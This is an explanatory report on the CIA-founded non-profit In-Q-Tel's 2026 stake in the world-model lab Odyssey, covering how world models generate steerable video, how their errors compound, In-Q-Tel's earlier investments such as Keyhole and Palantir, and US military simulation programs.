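# In-Q-Tel's June 2026 investment in Odyssey and the US security interest in world models

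## What In-Q-Tel is and what a world model does

On June 17, 2026, Odyssey, an AI lab in Palo Alto, California, announced a $310 million funding round. One of the investors was In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that the CIA set up in 1999 to find useful technology in the private sector. Odyssey makes world models, which are AI systems that learn, largely from video, how a scene changes over time. They then generate a moving simulation that a user can steer.

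### In-Q-Tel's origins and funding

In-Q-Tel, now usually called IQT, puts government money into start-ups whose products US security agencies might use. It grew out of a worry inside the CIA in the late 1990s that commercial firms had taken the lead in computing. The agency had once driven technology forward itself, with the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites, but engineers and capital had since followed the profits to the private sector. The CIA had few connections in Silicon Valley, and many people there knew little about what it needed, according to the agency's own early history of the venture, *In-Q-Tel: A New Partnership Between the CIA and the Private Sector*. Small companies also often turned down government work because of the cost of complying with federal purchasing rules.

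Ruth David, who had run the CIA's science and technology directorate, proposed a remedy. George Tenet, the CIA director, adopted it and in May 1998 announced plans for an "external nonprofit enterprise" with links to leading research around the country, as Molzahn recounts in *The CIA's In-Q-Tel Model* (2003). The officials who worked out the details rejected a purely government body because they doubted it could move fast enough. They spent four months testing the idea with venture capitalists, executives and congressional staff, then gave the project to Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Augustine established the corporation in February 1999, and it signed its first CIA contract in March. Its first-year budget was about $28 million.

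Legally, In-Q-Tel is a private charity with its own board. IQT's *our history* page describes it as "not a government entity nor a part of the CIA". It picks companies independently, and from the start it could sign deals without the CIA's approval, but the government funds it and is its customer. Molzahn found a good deal of coordination between the CIA and In-Q-Tel on business matters. Slides on the In-Q-Tel model from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe a five-year charter with an annual contract under it. In-Q-Tel puts profits from its shareholdings back into its own work.

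In 2003 the CIA was still In-Q-Tel's only funder. Its government partners now also include the National Security Agency, the FBI, the agencies that run spy satellites and analyze their images, the Department of Homeland Security, Cyber Command, the Space Force, the Army, the Navy, and the British and Australian intelligence communities. In October 2026 the research office of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, joined the CIA and In-Q-Tel in an agreement to search for commercial technology in six fields, including applied AI. The department hopes to get prototypes into battlefield evaluations within 12 months, according to *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026).

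The Next Web's *Odyssey took Nvidia's money* (2026) calls In-Q-Tel "CIA-linked", which is accurate but incomplete. The CIA founded the firm and remains a partner, but the investment doesn't show that the CIA itself is interested in Odyssey. It could have been meant to meet a need at any of more than a dozen agencies, or In-Q-Tel's own staff could have wanted a closer look at a new field.

In-Q-Tel's finances are modest by the standards of AI investment. Tax filings collected by ProPublica show revenue of $108.3 million, spending of $141.6 million and assets of $998 million for the year to March 2024. Odyssey's funding round alone was nearly three times that revenue.

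### From an agency's need to a purchase

A typical deal starts with a problem inside an agency. In the early 2000s, by Molzahn's account, a 13-person CIA office surveyed staff across the agency each year, ranked their needs and removed the classified details to produce a "problem set" that In-Q-Tel could take to outside companies. The entries were broad, and in 2001 they included secure mobile offices and technologies for privacy on the internet. The CIA was then the only customer, and the process must have changed as others joined, but In-Q-Tel's executives still describe a broadly similar one.

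In-Q-Tel then looks for a company that already has a suitable product, or nearly has one, and can also sell it to commercial customers, so that the company does not depend on the government to survive. Jenny Irvine, In-Q-Tel's vice president of technology, said in January 2026 that it reviews nearly 1,000 companies a year and makes about 80 investments, according to Aerospace America's *Not-for-Profit Serves as Strategic Investor to Bridge Government Capability Gaps*. The vetting is unusually technical. One chief executive recalled "a bunch of PhDs" asking questions in his office for two or three months, according to German (2025) in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*. In-Q-Tel also writes up companies that it does not back, so agencies learn from the search as well.

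If the company passes, In-Q-Tel chooses between two kinds of deal. Both give In-Q-Tel a small equity stake and the right to send an observer to board meetings.

- An equity-only investment is typically $250,000 to $500,000. IQT describes it as a window into new technology and a possible first step toward a later transfer to government.
- A technology development agreement is typically $500,000 to $3 million. It pays the company to adapt its product to the needs of security agencies and licenses the result. An older version of IQT's *our history* page called this a "work program", and the name has stuck.

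If a deal includes a work program, In-Q-Tel has asked for something specific, but an equity-only deal can mean little more than that it wants to watch the company. Odyssey's announcement gives neither the form of the deal nor the size of the stake. If In-Q-Tel kept to its published investment ranges, it supplied less than 1% of the $310 million.

The next stage is a trial. In the early CIA version, a pilot ran for 12 to 18 months, and a special fund paid for it so that the office testing the product did not have to. If the pilot succeeded, the CIA bought the technology under a contract separate from In-Q-Tel's investment, awarded either directly or after a limited competition. Projects tended to stall at this stage. An outside panel that reviewed In-Q-Tel for Congress in 2001 found few faults in how it chose companies but many in how the CIA adopted the technology, including a requirement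 that as many as six review boards approve new software before it could go onto the agency's systems.

By its own count, IQT now has a success rate of about 70% for pilots and about 50% for adoption. Aerospace America, which attributes these figures to Irvine, does not define adoption or give a time limit, so they are only a rough guide. Even at face value, they mean about half of the companies do not end up in government use.

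An investment therefore shows that In-Q-Tel's technical staff examined a company and thought its work relevant to national security, but not that an agency has tested or bought the product.

Odyssey's link to In-Q-Tel is public, but no government customer has been announced, which could mean either that Odyssey has none or that it has one that wishes to stay unnamed. German reports that some of In-Q-Tel's holdings are secret, as is the total it has invested, which he estimates from tax records to be at least $1.8 billion. Even companies that In-Q-Tel has publicly named may be unable to name their customers. Peter Hadrovic, whose firm makes a communicator that fits over a back tooth, told German that he had no customers he could name. Other companies can say more. In August 2026 Quantum Systems, a drone maker based in Germany, told Reuters that investors including In-Q-Tel had helped it win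 work with the CIA and the FBI. The Jerusalem Post carried the story as *CIA-backed investor helped top German drones firm break into US*.

### What a world model predicts

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the concept "loosely defined", and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what such a model should predict or how to build one. The psychologist Kenneth Craik described the underlying idea in 1943, before computers could run such a model. He proposed that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it before acting.

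Most current definitions of a world model share three terms, which the start-up World Labs sets out in *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026). The state is how things really are, whether or not anyone can see them. An observation is a camera's or other sensor's partial view of the state. An action is what a person or machine does in response, and it changes the state, which leads to a new observation. For a robot in a warehouse, the state includes the position of every box, the observation is the current camera image, and the action might be a left turn.

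A world model of Odyssey's kind learns to predict the next observation from the earlier ones and the action:

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, aₜ)

Here o stands for an observation, a for an action and t for the current moment, and the vertical bar means "given". The expression gives the probability of each possible next image, given all the images so far and the action just taken. Engineers train the model on recorded video. They have it predict what comes next, then adjust it to reduce the difference between the prediction and what really came next, and repeat this many times. Where the recordings also show which action someone took, the model can learn what actions do. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University, names data of this kind as the scarcest input in the field, because nobody can collect robot trajectories from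 the web as they collect text.

The rule yields a probability, because the past rarely determines the future. A car that has gone behind a truck may come out the other side or may have stopped. The latest image doesn't show the car, so the model also needs a run of earlier ones. In *The Dawn of a World Simulator* (2025), Oliver Cameron, Odyssey's co-founder and chief executive, gives the example of someone who turns on a bath tap, leaves the room and comes back some minutes later. To predict what they will see, a model has to keep track of the water level while the bath is out of view.

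One prediction covers a fraction of a second. To simulate anything longer, the model makes a rollout:

1. It starts from one or more real images, or from an image generated from a text description.
2. It takes in an action and predicts the next frame.
3. It adds that frame to the history, as though a camera had recorded it.
4. It takes in the next action, predicts again, and continues for as long as the user likes.

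After the first few steps, the model works mostly from its own output. The actions can come from a person with a keyboard or from a robot's policy, the learned rule by which it chooses what to do. When they come from a policy, the rollout can be used to train or test that policy without a physical robot.

This frame-by-frame procedure separates a world model from an ordinary video generator. In *Introducing Odyssey-1* (2025), Cameron explains that a typical video model produces a whole clip at once, with the end already settled when the clip begins. A user can't turn left partway through such a clip, whereas a world model can accept a new action at every frame.

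### Images, abstract states and game engines

Odyssey's models are generative, meaning that they predict images. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, the best-known advocate of a rival school, argues that predicting every pixel wastes a model's capacity on details that do not matter. A generative model of a windy street has to produce each moving leaf, but a driver only needs to know where the road and the other cars are.

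The alternative is to predict abstract states. Such a model first compresses each image into a much shorter list of numbers, z, and then learns to predict the next list from the current one and the action:

p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

A model that predicts a compressed version of a scene doesn't have to draw details such as leaves. Each step therefore takes little computation, and a robot can compare many possible plans in the time a generative model would need for one. However, the compression may discard details that later matter, and a person cannot tell whether a prediction makes sense just by looking at the numbers.

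The main question is whether a model can predict images well over long periods without learning how the world works. Cameron's bath example is an argument that it cannot, because the model must get the hidden water level right to get the picture right. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* is more skeptical. It argues that a video generator may produce realistic futures and still be unreliable for controlling a machine, because it has lost track of hidden objects or of what causes what. But the paper does not fully side with LeCun either. It argues that trying to rebuild the image is a good way to find out what a compressed state has left out, and that only testing will show how much the missing information matters. Predicting images suits a trainee or an analyst, who needs something to look at, while predicting only the compressed state can suit a drone choosing its next move.

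The dispute corresponds only roughly to a split in how people use the term "world model". An earlier survey, *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024), divides the field into work on representing the world internally and work on predicting its future. In-Q-Tel emphasizes representation. *What's Next*, a post on its website by Bekele, Golota and Schaeffer, defines a world model as "a system's internal representation of the physical world". Odyssey emphasizes prediction, and its software documentation defines its own model in terms of the next state "in the form of a video frame". A good model would satisfy both definitions, but a buyer could get a model that produces video frames without a dependable internal representation.

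Both kinds of world model differ from a game engine, the software behind video games and many military and industrial simulators. In an engine, programmers write the rules by hand. They place each object in the scene, store its position and speed as numbers, and write the formula that updates them (new position equals old position plus speed times elapsed time). If a player leaves a crate behind a wall, the crate stays there because its coordinates are still in memory. A generative world model may not store coordinates for the crate, so the crate will still be there when the player returns only if the model has learned that objects persist and has kept track of this one. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing progress this way, by moving an object, leaving and coming back.

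Engines are reliable, but specialists have to build each environment, and each engine simulates only what its rules describe. An engine made for colliding solid objects, for example, can't simulate weather. A world model can in principle produce a new street or forest from a sentence or a photograph, with smoke, water and crowds that would take a team of programmers weeks to write. That makes world models attractive to an agency that wants to simulate many places quickly. But the agency can't open the code and read the rule that produced a given result, as it could with an engine.

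### How errors compound

Since a rollout feeds predictions back in as inputs, small failure rates add up quickly. Suppose a model produces 20 frames a second, the rate that Odyssey gives for its Odyssey-2 Pro model. One minute is then 1,200 frames. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that each frame has a 0.1% chance of a serious error, such as a vehicle that vanishes or a wall that moves. Each frame is then fine with probability 0.999, and the chance that the whole minute is fine is

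0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30

or about 30%. Ten seconds would stay free of serious errors about 82% of the time. Five minutes would do so about once in 400 attempts. For the full minute to come out clean 99% of the time, the error rate would have to fall from one frame in 1,000 to about one in 120,000.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same for every frame, but it probably rises as the video goes on. Small faults, such as a blurred edge or a car that is slightly too long, also go back into the model. They make the next input less like the real video the model trained on, and predictions tend to get worse as the input becomes less familiar. Cameron describes this drift as one of the main difficulties in the field. Odyssey reduced it in its first public model by training further on footage from a small set of places, and accepted that the model would handle fewer kinds of scene.

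How much such errors matter depends on how the model is used. In entertainment, a vanishing car spoils a shot. If engineers train a robot's policy in the simulation, the policy may learn to rely on cars vanishing, and the people supervising it may see nothing wrong in the pictures. Zhang and colleagues warn that every system trained inside a flawed simulation silently inherits the flaw. Bekele and colleagues, who are technologists at In-Q-Tel, similarly write that errors can compound when a machine acts on a bad prediction. They recommend moving in stages from simulation to restricted real-world trials, with clear safety measures at each stage.

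## In-Q-Tel's AI investments from 1999 to 2026

For most of its history, In-Q-Tel has invested in software that helps agencies analyze information they already hold, such as documents, foreign-language text and satellite images. Odyssey's models instead generate scenes that no camera recorded. In-Q-Tel's most similar well-known investment was in Keyhole, more than 20 years ago, a small company whose 3D map of the Earth became Google Earth.

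### Search and translation in the early 2000s

In-Q-Tel's first investments in what would now count as AI were mostly in tools for searching and translating text. ArnoldIT's *Government High-Tech Investments* (2008) lists Stratify and Tacit Software under 2001, Attensity and MetaCarta under 2002, and Endeca, Inxight and Language Weaver under 2003. Endeca, Inxight and MetaCarta made search tools, and Language Weaver made machine translation software.

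In March 2003 In-Q-Tel agreed to pay Convera, which sold software for searching and categorizing documents, $1,532,500 to improve its products for intelligence agencies. This is one of the few In-Q-Tel deals with a public price. Convera had six months to make the improvements, according to In-Q-Tel's *$1.5 Million Contract Funds Product Development and Investment in Convera* (2003). In June of that year In-Q-Tel (2003) announced an investment in piXlogic, whose search engine worked on images, and said it was also a customer of the company.

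An Arabic or Russian name can have many English spellings, and a search for one will miss files that use another. Fortune's *Venture capitalism for spy games* (2013) reported that Basis Technology, an In-Q-Tel holding that could mine text in more than 20 languages, was helping the government standardize names so that analysts at the CIA and the National Security Agency would spell them the same way.

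### Keyhole and Google Earth

Keyhole's technology came out of flight simulators. In the 1990s the computer maker Silicon Graphics sold graphics hardware for them, and its engineers invented a method called clip mapping. It draws the area being viewed in high resolution and everything around it in low resolution, so the computer doesn't have to process the whole picture in full detail. A user could fly smoothly from space down to a mountainside in the Alps, but only on a machine that cost $250,000. Several of the engineers left, worked on a software version and founded Keyhole to bring it to ordinary PCs, according to Trajectory Magazine's *The Genesis of Google Earth*. Sony and the chipmaker Nvidia, which later also backed Odyssey, provided Keyhole's first outside funding in early 2001.

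Keyhole's first product, EarthViewer, combined public satellite images with aerial photographs of large American cities. Keyhole aimed it at the property and travel businesses, but civil engineers also bought it. Intelligence agencies liked it but wanted to use it with classified images, which they could not put on a company's public server. Keyhole therefore made a version that customers could run on a private network with their own data.

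The most interested agency was the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), now the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which makes maps and analyzes satellite images. Its deputy director, Joanne Isham, had worked at the CIA, knew In-Q-Tel and suggested using it. In the summer of 2002, NIMA became a limited partner in In-Q-Tel through the CIA. That arrangement may be why accounts from 2003 still name the CIA as the only funder. Robert Zitz, who ran NIMA's research directorate, discussed the agency's most urgent needs with In-Q-Tel, which then searched for ways to meet them and found Keyhole.

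In-Q-Tel invested in Keyhole in February 2003 with NIMA's money, its first deal for an agency other than the CIA. In-Q-Tel (2003) announced the investment on June 25 and said that it was buying equity and also working with Keyhole to make the software compatible with more kinds of government data. By In-Q-Tel's current terms, that looks more like a work program than an equity-only stake.

Zitz said in the announcement that NIMA was using the software to support the Pentagon within two weeks of the deal. The invasion of Iraq began in March. Military planners used Keyhole to move through images and other data about target areas, and analysts used it to assess strike damage, a task that had previously taken a lot of labor. Route Fifty's *In-Q-Tel investment proves its worth in Iraq* (2003) described how television networks used the same software with publicly available satellite images to produce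 virtual flights over the war zone. CNN sometimes showed the software several times an hour.

Keyhole was still small after its success in Iraq. It had 29 employees, and a professional subscription cost $599 a year. One of its founders recalled on a Google blog (2008) that the company had concentrated on mapping the United States, which is a little more than 6% of the world's land surface. Another founder, Brian McClendon, thought Keyhole would have needed about a decade to collect detailed images of the rest.

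Google bought Keyhole in October 2004 for an undisclosed sum. It cut the price of one version of the software from $69.95 to $29.95 the same day, according to In-Q-Tel's *Google Acquires Keyhole Corporation* (2004). In June 2005 it released the software free as Google Earth. People had downloaded it more than 100 million times by the end of 2006, according to Government Executive's *Worldly View* (2006). That article gives NGA too much credit when it says Keyhole "got off the ground" with the agency's financing. Nvidia and Sony had invested two years earlier, and Google's money gave Google Earth the reach that made it famous.

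The government remained a customer. Google released an edition of Google Earth for private networks in 2006, and NGA invested in it in 2008 and built globes that displayed classified data. By 2017, more than 30,000 people a day at the CIA, the FBI, the military commands and elsewhere depended on these globes. However, the market was too narrow for Google to make money developing the product. Google announced in 2015 that it would retire the private edition, and it ended support in March 2017. It also published the 470,000 lines of code so that users could maintain the software themselves, and NGA promised to help them until at least 2022. In-Q-Tel prefers companies with commercial customers, but such companies can lose interest in the government.

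Keyhole and Odyssey were both young companies with roots in computer graphics or video when In-Q-Tel invested in them, and both let a user move around in a picture of the world. But NIMA told In-Q-Tel what it needed before the search began, then paid for the stake in Keyhole and began using the product almost immediately. There is no record of an agency doing any of this for Odyssey. Keyhole displayed photographs of real places, so an analyst could use it to see whether a bomb had destroyed a building. A world model can only predict what the building would look like, which might help someone prepare for a mission but is not evidence of what happened.

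### From Palantir to Anduril

Palantir, which makes software for combining and searching large collections of data, is probably In-Q-Tel's best-known investment. In 2005 it had no customers and no investor except its co-founder Peter Thiel, according to Truthdig's *How the Government Outsourced Intelligence to Silicon Valley*, which is critical of the relationship. In-Q-Tel invested $2 million, a figure Built In's *Inside Palantir* also gives. Truthdig argues that the money mattered much less than what came with it: access to secret CIA databases, help from the agency's technical experts and introductions to possible clients in Washington.

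Palantir first became known for counterterrorism work. By 2016 its commercial business was growing quickly, according to Fortune's *How Palantir made it big on big data* (2025). In July 2025 German put its value at $250 billion, more than Lockheed Martin's or Northrop Grumman's, though its annual revenue was under $3 billion.

By the 2010s intelligence agencies needed to process far more data, and In-Q-Tel invested in the software that machine learning runs on as well as in analysts' tools. In June 2016 it backed Databricks to supply the agencies with a cloud version of Apache Spark, which splits large computations among many machines. The date comes from *Top 10 IQT portfolio companies 2025*, a post by the data vendor Dakota.

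In-Q-Tel also backed companies that collect the images. It says it was among the earliest investors in start-ups that build satellites and rockets. Its holdings include ICEYE, a remote-sensing company, and ConstellR, whose small satellites measure land temperature. An early In-Q-Tel quarterly recap lists ConstellR alongside Bigeye, whose software checks data quality.

In-Q-Tel moved closer to autonomous machines in 2017, when it invested in Anduril. The company makes drones, sensors and other military hardware, along with Lattice, the AI software that connects them. According to In-Q-Tel's *Anduril*, the technology has since become widely used in US border security. Anduril no longer needs an investor of In-Q-Tel's size. It raised $5 billion in 2026, in one of several very large rounds for defense companies that KPMG (2026) noted.

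Palantir and Anduril are poor guides to Odyssey's future. They are memorable exceptions among the more than 800 companies In-Q-Tel has backed, and both set out to sell to the government. Odyssey first aimed at film and games, and it already has far more private money than Palantir had in 2005. It does not need rescuing, but In-Q-Tel's introductions could still be useful to it.

### Recent AI holdings

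Steve Bowsher, In-Q-Tel's chief executive, has written that he lived through "countless false dawns of AI" and that the present one is different. In *AI and the New World of Security Innovation*, he expects assistants built on generative AI to find patterns in large amounts of open information and to improve translation. The search companies of 2001 were working on the same problem with less capable tools. Bowsher also expects AI to predict people's behavior from their past actions, which would help agencies decide where to collect intelligence. He says understanding how AI systems reach their decisions is an important aim for In-Q-Tel. This would be hard with Odyssey's models because they contain no readable rules for how a scene changes.

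In-Q-Tel publishes a list of new holdings every quarter. The table covers the main AI companies in five of these lists: the *IQT Quarterly Recap* for spring 2025 (published in July 2025), summer 2025 (October 2025) and fall 2025 (January 2026), the *Quarterly Recap Blog* of April 2026, and the spring 2026 list. For each company, the table gives the quarter in which In-Q-Tel added it to its public portfolio, but the deal itself may be older.

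| Company | Quarter added | Product | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HavocAI | Spring 2025 | Autonomous boats | Letting one operator control thousands of vessels |
| Rune Technologies | Summer 2025 | AI logistics software | Managing supplies, equipment and staff where connections are poor |
| Starcloud | Summer 2025 | Satellite carrying graphics chips | Computing in orbit |
| Sakana AI | Fall 2025 | New AI architectures inspired by evolution and group behavior | More adaptive and efficient learning |
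| Lila Sciences | Fall 2025 | AI research platform with automated experiments | Discoveries in biology and materials |
| Syntiant | Fall 2025 | Very low-power AI chips | Running AI on a device without the cloud |
| EdgeCortix | Fall 2025, listed again in winter | Energy-efficient AI chips | Autonomous systems and real-time analysis |
| Bifrost AI | Winter 2025–26 | Generated 3D data | Training AI and robots for aerospace and defense |
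| Armadin | Winter 2025–26 | AI agents that carry out simulated cyberattacks | Finding weaknesses that attackers could exploit |
| Eridu | Winter 2025–26 | Networking hardware | Removing bottlenecks in AI data centers |
| Sygaldry | Winter 2025–26 | AI servers with quantum processors | Faster training and running of AI |
| Mueon | Spring 2026 | Compact computing units | Data centers for AI |
| Odyssey | Spring 2026 | World models | Robotics and immersive training |

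Nearly half of these companies sell hardware for running AI. In-Q-Tel doesn't describe any of them as a developer of large language models, although some, such as Armadin, presumably build on other companies' models. The size of In-Q-Tel's deals may partly explain this, since a few million dollars can pay a chip start-up to adapt a product but makes little difference to a laboratory that spends billions on training. Odyssey is unusual among In-Q-Tel's recent AI holdings because it trains its own large models, as do Sakana AI and perhaps Lila Sciences.

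Some companies in In-Q-Tel's portfolio defend against AI or use it in cyber conflict. In April 2025, In-Q-Tel added GetReal Security, which detects deepfakes, to its portfolio, according to The Washington Times (2025). That month's *IQT Quarterly Recap* also introduced Dreadnode, which works on offensive security (attacking computer systems to test them).

Among In-Q-Tel's AI investments, Bifrost AI is the most similar to Odyssey. It generates artificial 3D data for training robots and image-recognition systems on scenes that would be expensive or dangerous to photograph. Odyssey could serve some of the same customers. But a world model has to predict what happens after someone acts, while a training image only has to look right and be labeled correctly. In-Q-Tel does not say that Bifrost's product makes such predictions.

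*In-Q-Tel*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the firm, lists an older holding, Forterra, which made "virtual worlds for training". The entry gives neither a date nor the product's users. In-Q-Tel has also built Snow Globe, an experimental simulator for war games. Odyssey is the only company in the five recaps that In-Q-Tel describes as building world models.

In *DIBS*, an essay that In-Q-Tel published in October 2025, staff member Megan Anderson argues that start-ups need test environments close to real operations, but that field data is still the best way to check whether a system works. Her examples are drone makers. Quantum Systems often updates its aircraft in Ukraine after hearing from soldiers there, and Neros, founded by former drone pilots, refines its drones with data from real use. A world model could help such companies try out changes between field tests, but in Anderson's view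 it could not replace those tests.

### How much one addition signals

Odyssey joined In-Q-Tel's public portfolio in spring 2026 with four other companies. Edge makes portable power and communications systems for teams in remote or contested places. Mueon packs computing, memory, power and cooling into small blocks for AI data centers. Harbinger Motors builds electric and hybrid trucks for commercial fleets, and QuantWare makes processors for quantum computers.

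The list, which also includes delivery trucks, suggests that In-Q-Tel spreads small amounts across many fields. Odyssey's presence on it shows only that world models are now one of those fields, not that they are a priority for American intelligence. The winter list was just as mixed, with fusion energy, batteries and gas tanks next to AI.

The Washington Times reported that In-Q-Tel made its 800th investment in April 2025, having made 325 by eight years earlier. That is about 60 a year, compared with fewer than 20 a year in its first 18 years. The faster pace is another reason why a new holding is probably weaker evidence of an agency's needs than it was when In-Q-Tel backed Keyhole. German's estimate of at least $1.8 billion, spread over the more than 800 companies he counted by July 2025, averages a little over $2 million each.

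In-Q-Tel's investments are small, but they may still reflect good judgment. It held stakes in 32 of the companies in the 2025 NatSec 100, an annual index of fast-growing, venture-backed defense start-ups. According to German, no other fund had stakes in nearly as many. In-Q-Tel has also invested in more than 50 companies now worth over $1 billion each. Some investors treat its vetting as a recommendation, and In-Q-Tel says that commercial investors typically invest about $40 for every dollar it invests.

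Odyssey's addition deserves more weight for two reasons. First, In-Q-Tel had already made its interest in world models public in an essay published in February 2026. Second, Bowsher announced a change of strategy in May. In-Q-Tel would make fewer, bigger bets in areas that include autonomy, critical infrastructure and contested logistics (supplying forces under threat), according to Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026). If each new holding is now a bigger bet, it should be stronger evidence of what In-Q-Tel wants.

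It is hard to tell whether Odyssey belongs to that strategy. In-Q-Tel's *Preparing America for the new era of forward deployed conflict* divides the strategy into intelligence, manufacturing and integration. The integration part calls for AI-guided machines that can make decisions on board, and engineers could train such machines in a world model. But Edge's equipment is a more obvious fit, and In-Q-Tel may have settled on Odyssey before the change. The spring list has five companies, down from 16 in the winter list, but the summer 2025 list had only three.

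The public lists are also incomplete. In-Q-Tel says it makes about 80 investments a year, which would mean about 100 over the five quarters in the table, but the recaps for those quarters name only 45 different companies. Further investments in existing holdings may explain part of the gap, and In-Q-Tel may leave out some less interesting companies. Others are probably secret. In-Q-Tel may therefore have invested in world-model companies other than Odyssey, but outsiders have no way to check.

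### Criticisms and replies

That secrecy is one of the main complaints against In-Q-Tel. Hundreds of its investments are secret for national security reasons, according to The Washington Times. Even an old and famous deal can be hard to research. When someone asked the CIA for its correspondence about Keyhole and Google's purchase of the company, the agency refused, citing Freedom of Information Act exemptions for classified material and material protected by other laws. In an appeal now among the CIA's released files, the requester pointed out that the agency itself had announced the investment.

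Some of this secrecy is defensible, because a supplier's name can reveal what an agency is working on. But it also protects In-Q-Tel from scrutiny. The public knows about Keyhole and Palantir, which In-Q-Tel discusses openly, but cannot count the secret investments that failed.

Critics have also raised conflicts of interest. German notes that members of In-Q-Tel's board have in a few cases had ties to companies it backed, and In-Q-Tel does not follow the government's normal purchasing rules. Press reports have also pointed to its chief executive's $2 million salary, which is high for a non-profit. Sue Gordon, a former CIA officer who helped create In-Q-Tel, replied that the head of Northrop Grumman earns far more and that reporters overlook "what exists because of it". Bowsher says making money is not the main goal. Neither addresses the board members' ties to companies. A director with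 a personal interest in a company could still gain from In-Q-Tel's investment in it, even if In-Q-Tel is not seeking a profit.

In-Q-Tel argues that adapting a commercial product costs taxpayers much less than developing one from scratch, especially when private investors share the expense. It also says it helps companies that ordinary venture capital firms ignore. Bounce Imaging, for example, makes a camera-covered ball that soldiers or police can throw into a room before they enter, a product whose market is too small for most investors. When In-Q-Tel backed the company in 2018, it had annual sales of about $1 million. By mid-2025, Bounce Imaging expected annual sales of $15 million and nearly 1,000 systems in use at the Defense Department.

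This argument is much weaker for Odyssey. Private investors were ready to supply nearly all of its $310 million, and the company would almost certainly have gone ahead without In-Q-Tel. The stake is good value for the public only if agencies learn something from it or get a version of the product that suits their needs.

The most serious criticism may be that agencies use too few of the products. In-Q-Tel's own adoption rate is about 50%. In-Q-Tel responds that some 500 technologies from its portfolio have moved into government, but one company can account for several of these, and In-Q-Tel does not say how long agencies kept using them.

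In-Q-Tel's staff can point to cases where the link to a government user saved a product. Altaeros built an unmanned blimp to carry communications antennas, but it tore apart during a demonstration for In-Q-Tel and an agency whose name is still secret. The agency wanted the product and suggested a stronger fabric from one of the military's suppliers, and the next version worked.

The October 2026 agreement with the Department of War tries to arrange for such users in advance. In-Q-Tel will find and vet companies, and the department will name an office to sponsor each technology and a route into service, according to *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters*. The department hopes prototypes will reach field evaluations within a year. That would take them past the point where many used to stall, though they would still only be in testing. The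 first joint pilots were due to begin within weeks, and the announcement did not name the companies involved.

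## Military and intelligence simulation programs up to 2026

US agencies were already funding a lot of simulation work when In-Q-Tel invested in Odyssey. They used or hoped to use it to forecast food shortages, rehearse missions, plan battles, train robots and test aircraft. Very little of the work they have made public involves a world model like Odyssey's.

The programs differ in where a simulation's rules come from. In a hand-built simulation, people write the rules, and surveys or artists supply the places. Other programs train a model on data about one system, such as a particular aircraft, and the model learns only how that system behaves. A general world model learns from varied video and can simulate places that nobody modeled beforehand. Zhang and colleagues note that AI researchers' early world models worked only in narrow environments with explicit rules. Most military simulators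 still have the same limits.

### World Modelers

DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research, created a program called World Modelers to build causal models of crises, starting with food shortages. The program did not involve generated scenes.

Whether a district runs short of food can depend on rainfall, soil, water supplies, market prices and fighting, and specialists may model each of these separately. To combine the models, an analyst has to make one model's output fit another's input and find a place for knowledge that exists only in words, such as a report that traders avoid a dangerous road. DARPA's *World Modelers* describes technology that would combine both kinds of knowledge, with dozens of models connected by thousands of pathways. The agency wanted numerical projections within weeks or even hours, although analyses of much simpler systems took months or years. Questions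 would typically concern conditions in a city or district one to five years ahead, leaving time to prevent a crisis.

In the terms used for Odyssey's models, the condition of the district is the state, and a shipment of food aid would be an action. But people choose the variables, and an analyst can follow the causal links to see why the model predicts a shortage. DARPA's description gives no dates or results, so it doesn't show whether the program met its goals for speed. The program's name can also mislead anyone who measures government interest in world models by searching for the phrase.

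### One World Terrain

One World Terrain is a 3D model of the Earth's surface that the Army uses for training. It does for simulators roughly what Keyhole did for analysts' screens. The mapping company Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, has supplied the data since 2019. On February 25, 2026, Vantor (2026) announced a contract worth up to $217 million, including four optional years, to move from prototypes to full production. Defense Daily's *Army Awards Vantor $217 Million Contract To Transition One World Terrain* reports that the prototyping lasted six years. The contract's maximum value is about 70 times the most that In-Q-Tel typically spends on a technology development agreement.

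Vantor's software combines satellite and drone images into a 3D surface and covers it with real textures. The company says the surface is accurate to within 3 meters in all dimensions. That is enough to plan a convoy's route, but an error of nearly 3 meters could put a doorway on the wrong side of an alley. Vantor plans to add more detailed patches, some of them from drone images, for the areas where units train. Its *Proven in the real world* page describes 3D terrain in soldiers' operational headsets as well as in training, so the same kind of data can serve both.

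Two other Army programs supply the events that take place on the simulated terrain. One puts soldiers into shared virtual training, and the other runs large exercises with computer-generated forces. A world model could in principle generate both the terrain and the events, even for a town with few photographs.

That would be risky for mission rehearsal, in which soldiers practice a planned operation in a simulation of the place where it will happen. If no satellite or drone has photographed the back of a building, a map made from images may have an obvious gap, but a generative model would fill it with a convincing wall, perhaps with a door that does not exist. Invented detail matters much less in general training, where any plausible street will do.

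### TIAMAT and the case for rough simulation

Another DARPA program, Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies (TIAMAT), aims to train a drone or robot in simulation and have it work in a real place the same day. Engineers usually build a model of the machine, train it in the most realistic simulation they can make, then transfer what it has learned to the hardware. For military machines, the training alone can take months or even years, according to DARPA. Machines trained this way also adapt poorly to new places, so a drone that learned to fly over a dense city may do badly on a coast.

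This loss of performance is called the sim-to-real gap. *From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) divides it into failures of perception, planning and control. A machine may misread a road sign whose color differs from the simulated one, or fail to plan around an unexpected barrier. A four-legged robot that ran smoothly in simulation may lose its footing in mud.

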